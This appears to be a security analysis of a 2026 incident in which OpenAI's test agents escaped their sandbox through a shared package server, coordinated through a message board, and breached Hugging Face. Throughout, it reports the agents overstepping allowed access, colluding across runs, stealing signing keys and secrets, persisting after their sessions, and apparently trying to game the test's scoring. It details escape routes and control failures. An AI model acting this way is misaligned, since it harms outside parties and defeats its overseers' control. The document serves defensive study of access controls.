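In the last row, the service only stores text. The 20 agents hold 40 permissions between them, easily enough to cover all 12 stores. If a compromised agent can get the others to post their credentials, it can reach everything that any of them can reach.

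### Reach over time

An arrow lasts only while the credential it depends on is valid or, for work inside a container, while the container is running. A path counts only if the attacker can follow its arrows in order, each before it disappears.

Suppose the coding agent's container runs from 12:00 to 12:35. At 12:30 the attacker uses the agent's token to obtain a one-hour credential for the build system and copies it to another machine. At 13:20 the attacker exchanges that credential for a one-hour credential for the trial servers, which expires at 14:20. The attacker keeps access for an hour and 45 minutes after the container has ended, even though each credential lasts only an hour. A longer chain would extend that access further. The shop can prevent this by never issuing a credential that outlives the one presented for it, or by checking at each exchange that the original container is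 still running.

A compromised agent can also use stored files to reach containers that run only after its own has been terminated. Suppose the build system holds its credential only from 2:00 to 2:20 at night, long after the agent's container is gone. This timing prevents the agent from using the credential directly, but the agent can leave a test in the repository for the nightly build to run. Stored files repeatedly connected containers that never ran at the same time in OpenAI's research environment in 2026.

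### From a shared credential to the internet

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Each run had its own container with no direct route to the internet. The agents needed software packages, which they got from Artifactory, the package server OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Many workloads used the same Artifactory credential. Every container could therefore reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could reach the internet, because it fetches packages from there.

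On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them, using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI says the agents did not need a software flaw to do this. The shared credential was enough, although OpenAI calls it a reader's credential in its own timeline.

On 26 June agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into administrator access and created two administrator accounts. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The first confirmed case of agents running their own code inside Artifactory came on 29 June. Their activity continued until it overloaded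 the server late on 4 July.

On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the requests that had led to administrator access. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents used the rebuilt server to reach the internet again.

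The revocation disabled the credential, but the new server evidently accepted requests from some callers without one. On 9 July it issued agents anonymous tokens valid for a year. Restricting an agent's identity can't limit its access to a server that doesn't check who is calling. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the release notes for the repaired version of Artifactory warn that the flaws it fixes could combine into a critical attack if an operator enables anonymous access. The setting is off by default, and the notes advise against enabling it in production.

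Some restrictions held. Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed, as did attempts to turn the anonymous tokens into administrator access. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from connecting directly to the internet, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

Outside OpenAI, the agents could use any working credential that somebody had left in public. On 9 July they found one for a stranger's account at a storage service, and on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The Hacker News reports that agents used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the intrusion. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. A review of OpenAI's own permissions would not have shown any of these credentials.

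An attack could also have spread through Artifactory to the other workloads that used it. On 9 July agents replaced a trusted container image in its cache with their own. Any workload that later fetched the image by name would have run the agents' code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The shop can guard against this by fetching images by digest.

### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. The summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists about 17,600 recovered actions, from 9 to 13 July. The agents got in by exploiting flaws in the workers, the programs that process datasets users have uploaded. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 workers.

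Scoping worked most clearly for the identity of a node, the machine that hosts the workers. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a node's temporary credentials from a compromised worker. The credentials let it read that node and its own pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list resources more widely and to read stored secrets.

Another agent gained much more access with the same kind of credential. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an independent blog's analysis of Hugging Face's timeline, explains that the agent used a node's credentials to request tokens for the storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. Kubernetes lets a node request tokens for the pods it hosts, and a storage driver normally runs a pod on every node. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission rule blocked privileged pods. The agent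 created a pod with access to the host's files and took full control of the node.

In the graph, the node's "can use" arrows showed limited direct access, but its "can obtain a credential for" arrow led to an account that could create pods across the whole cluster. Someone who reviewed only the node's own permissions would have correctly concluded that it couldn't read the cluster's secrets, but would have missed its path to that account.

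The agents then read the secrets anyway. One production secret held 136 keys, according to trackr.live. Another held the credential of a connector that several clusters shared. The connector belonged to `system:masters`, a built-in group whose members can do anything in a cluster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) attributes the connector's membership to a provisioning error. A key for the company's private network let the agents reach 181 enrolled devices from a machine outside the network.

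Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the resulting access somewhat differently. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face said the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second, while OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single worker to this level of control.

The agents also gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. One agent opened a draft change request and triggered the build system, but the change never reached production. trackr.live credits a policy that blocked malicious edits to the build scripts when the system was about to run them. The policy applied regardless of who sent the change, so a valid credential didn't bypass it.

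| Credential | Who held it | What it opened | When access ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential | Many research workloads | Packages, the message board and, through a flaw, administrator access | 5 July, when OpenAI revoked it |
| Artifactory administrator accounts | Agents, from 26 June | Running code inside Artifactory | 5 July, when OpenAI took the server offline |
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | One agent, then readers of the board, from 10 July | Writing to Hugging Face's platform | Unclear |
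| Node and worker credentials | Agents, from 11 July | Private dataset rows, and tokens for other accounts | By 16 July |
| Connector credential | Agents, from 11 July | Administrator access to clusters | By 16 July |
| Hugging Face signing key | Agents, by 12 July | Forged identity tokens | Hugging Face replaced the key after the intrusion |
| Artifactory signing key | Agents, on 13 and 19 July | Forged administrator tokens | 20 July, when OpenAI began blocking access to the server |

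Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials by 16 July. The agents may have lost access earlier, since the last recorded action was on 13 July, after Hugging Face cut the network connection.

The agents took far less than they could reach. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to the test. It believes the agents wanted the solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, they had little use for most of what they could open, and an attacker after customers' data or money could have done much more with the same access.

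### Two stolen signing keys

Anyone with an issuer's private key can create and correctly sign a token with whatever name, audience and expiry time a service expects.

The agents took such a key from one of Hugging Face's stored secrets and used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. trackr.live argues that the usual limits on tokens give very little protection against forgery, because someone who holds the key can make a new token when one expires and fill in the right audience. The issuer's log won't show the forged token, because the issuer never handled it. A service may still refuse a forged token on other grounds, for instance if its own rules don't allow the named user to read the file.

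A forged token works until it expires or the service stops trusting the key. The attacker chooses the expiry time, so the defender controls only the second limit. Replacing the key isn't enough, because services often keep a copy of the issuer's public keys. If the shop withdraws a key and its order database refreshes its copy every six hours, forged tokens may keep working there for up to six hours. The shop should know how often each service refreshes its copy and how to force a refresh.

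An attacker who controls the issuer can have tokens signed even if the key is kept in hardware, so trackr.live proposes putting a small signing service in front of the key. The service would check each token's name, audience and lifetime before signing, limit the number of signatures and keep its own log.

OpenAI also lost a signing key on 13 July, when agents took over the rebuilt Artifactory through another flaw, stole the key that signs its administrator tokens and forged a token. Six days later, agents in a separate run with a different model could still use the key because the stolen key material was in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read.

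That run led to the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets store. These included Artifactory's master keys, as well as credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 the agents controlled the machine running their container, and at 16:48 an agent created another Artifactory administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

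*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk in which OpenAI described how its agents became administrators of its cluster. Service accounts with too many permissions helped them, as at Hugging Face.

Early on 20 July, responders ended six pods that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories used as message boards. At 00:55, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs, they deleted the account from 16:48, which still existed because ending a run doesn't remove the accounts it created.

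### A message board that outlived the containers

OpenAI gave every run its own container so that agents working on different tasks couldn't affect one another. But Wijk and colleagues, from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

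Many of these agents started after the first messages appeared. OpenAI launched further sets on 10 and 11 July, and the new agents found the board with its instructions, tools and stolen credentials already there. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. Some agents left programs that reported to the board after the agents' runs had ended. Each agent started in a fresh container with a clean file system, but it could read Artifactory to recover what earlier agents had learned.

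The attack seems to have slowed partly because runs ended. By the morning of 12 July many runs had finished, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents had also found little that helped them cheat, so the drop can't all be due to the missing coordinators.

Container resets also removed parts of the agents' transcripts, and the investigators estimate that they saw a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

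The shop faces the same problem on a smaller scale if all runs of its coding agent share a package cache. One run could leave an instruction or a credential there for the next. To prevent this, the shop could give each run a temporary copy of the cache and delete it afterwards, or let runs read from a shared cache that only a separate, trusted program can fill. The shop also has to check whether a supposedly read-only service stores anything about the requests it receives, since the agents on Artifactory passed messages in folder names.

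### What each control would have changed

Nobody can run July again with different controls, so the judgements that follow are inferences from what the companies and investigators reported.

Separate identities would probably have changed little. The flaw that agents exploited on 26 June worked with an ordinary credential, so an agent with its own credential could have exploited it too. After the rebuild, agents didn't need a credential at all. With separate identities, responders could have seen which agents were writing to the board, and OpenAI could have confined each agent to its own part of Artifactory, though it would still have had to write and enforce the rules for doing so.

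**Narrower rights for the package server** would probably have kept the July agents off the internet. If Artifactory had held only packages that staff had already approved and had no outside connection, agents that took control of it could not have used it to get beyond the research environment. However, an agent needing a new package would have to wait for someone to add it. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment after the incident, but another agent got out through the name server in September, so every shared service with an outside connection needs narrower rights too.

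Narrower rights at Hugging Face would have reduced the damage more than the chance of a break-in. Without the storage driver's wide role and the connector's membership of `system:masters`, the agents would probably have been confined to the compromised workers and their nodes for longer, perhaps until somebody noticed them. noze reports that Hugging Face has since stopped pods from reaching the service that hands out node credentials, which would have blocked the first step beyond the workers. Some private data would still have leaked. OpenAI describes an agent that copied rows from a private dataset using a worker's own credential, which the worker presumably needed for its job.

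The July events support least privilege much more strongly than short-lived tokens, though commentary on the intrusion gives such tokens a good deal of credit. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* lists both, along with monitoring, as the answer to such attacks. The storage driver's tokens lasted 24 hours, but cutting that to one hour would hardly have mattered while the agent controlled a node and could request more. The signing keys then made token lifetimes irrelevant. Expiry would have helped most with the publicly exposed tokens. If the 14 user tokens had expired before 10 July, the agents would have had to find another way to upload their datasets.

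Ending idle containers would not have helped, because the agents were busy. A fixed maximum lifetime might have, since some runs had budgets large enough to last several days and the attack slowed when the coordinators' runs ended. But new agents could have taken over the coordinators' work, because the board would still have been in place.

Stopping suspicious runs could have prevented the intrusion, depending on what OpenAI did next. If responders had stopped the run on 27 June, they would have done so before the first confirmed execution of agents' code in Artifactory, but after the agents had made themselves administrators. Stopping the run alone would probably only have delayed the intrusion. Even after OpenAI shut down the server, revoked the credentials and repaired the flaw on 5 July, agents were back on the internet within three days.

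The decision to resume the tests on 7 July therefore seems more important. The runs that attacked Hugging Face started afterwards and couldn't have happened if OpenAI had kept the tests off. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board. The repairs dealt with one flaw and one credential, and the tests resumed with many agents and a shared server, as before.

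By 19 July it was too late to help Hugging Face. A pause within an hour of the alert, roughly what OpenAI's later shutdown rules require, would still have come before the agents read the 956 secrets.

Hugging Face had a chance to intervene too. Several of its security systems produced signals during the attack, most of which fell on a weekend, but according to trackr.live none paged the on-call team. If an automatic rule had terminated the first compromised worker, the agents could have attacked the next one in the same way, and they later built a fleet across eleven nodes that restarted itself. To stop them, Hugging Face would have had to suspend all dataset processing, interrupting a service its users rely on. That would have been hard to justify on a weak signal, but reasonable once a worker had begun to request tokens for other accounts.

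**Access governance** might have removed some of these arrows weeks or years earlier, without anyone having to detect an attack or foresee that an AI agent would look for this access. A list of every account in `system:masters`, with a reason for each, would probably have exposed the connector. Hugging Face could also search the public datasets it hosts for its users' tokens and revoke any it finds.

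Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's observation that agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can test. Human attackers might have overlooked a badly configured connector for a long time. When hundreds of agents try different paths at once and share the results, it's safer to assume that they will find every one.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller's finding that OpenAI's agents had used two users' accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like probing but found no sign of a breach. OpenAI's August report had disclosed that a stolen token was used that day, but the researchers say the activity went further. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching it in May could have prevented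 the July attack. It might have, but OpenAI caught its agents misusing Artifactory in June and again in early July, and both times it let them continue or restart with a route to the internet still open.
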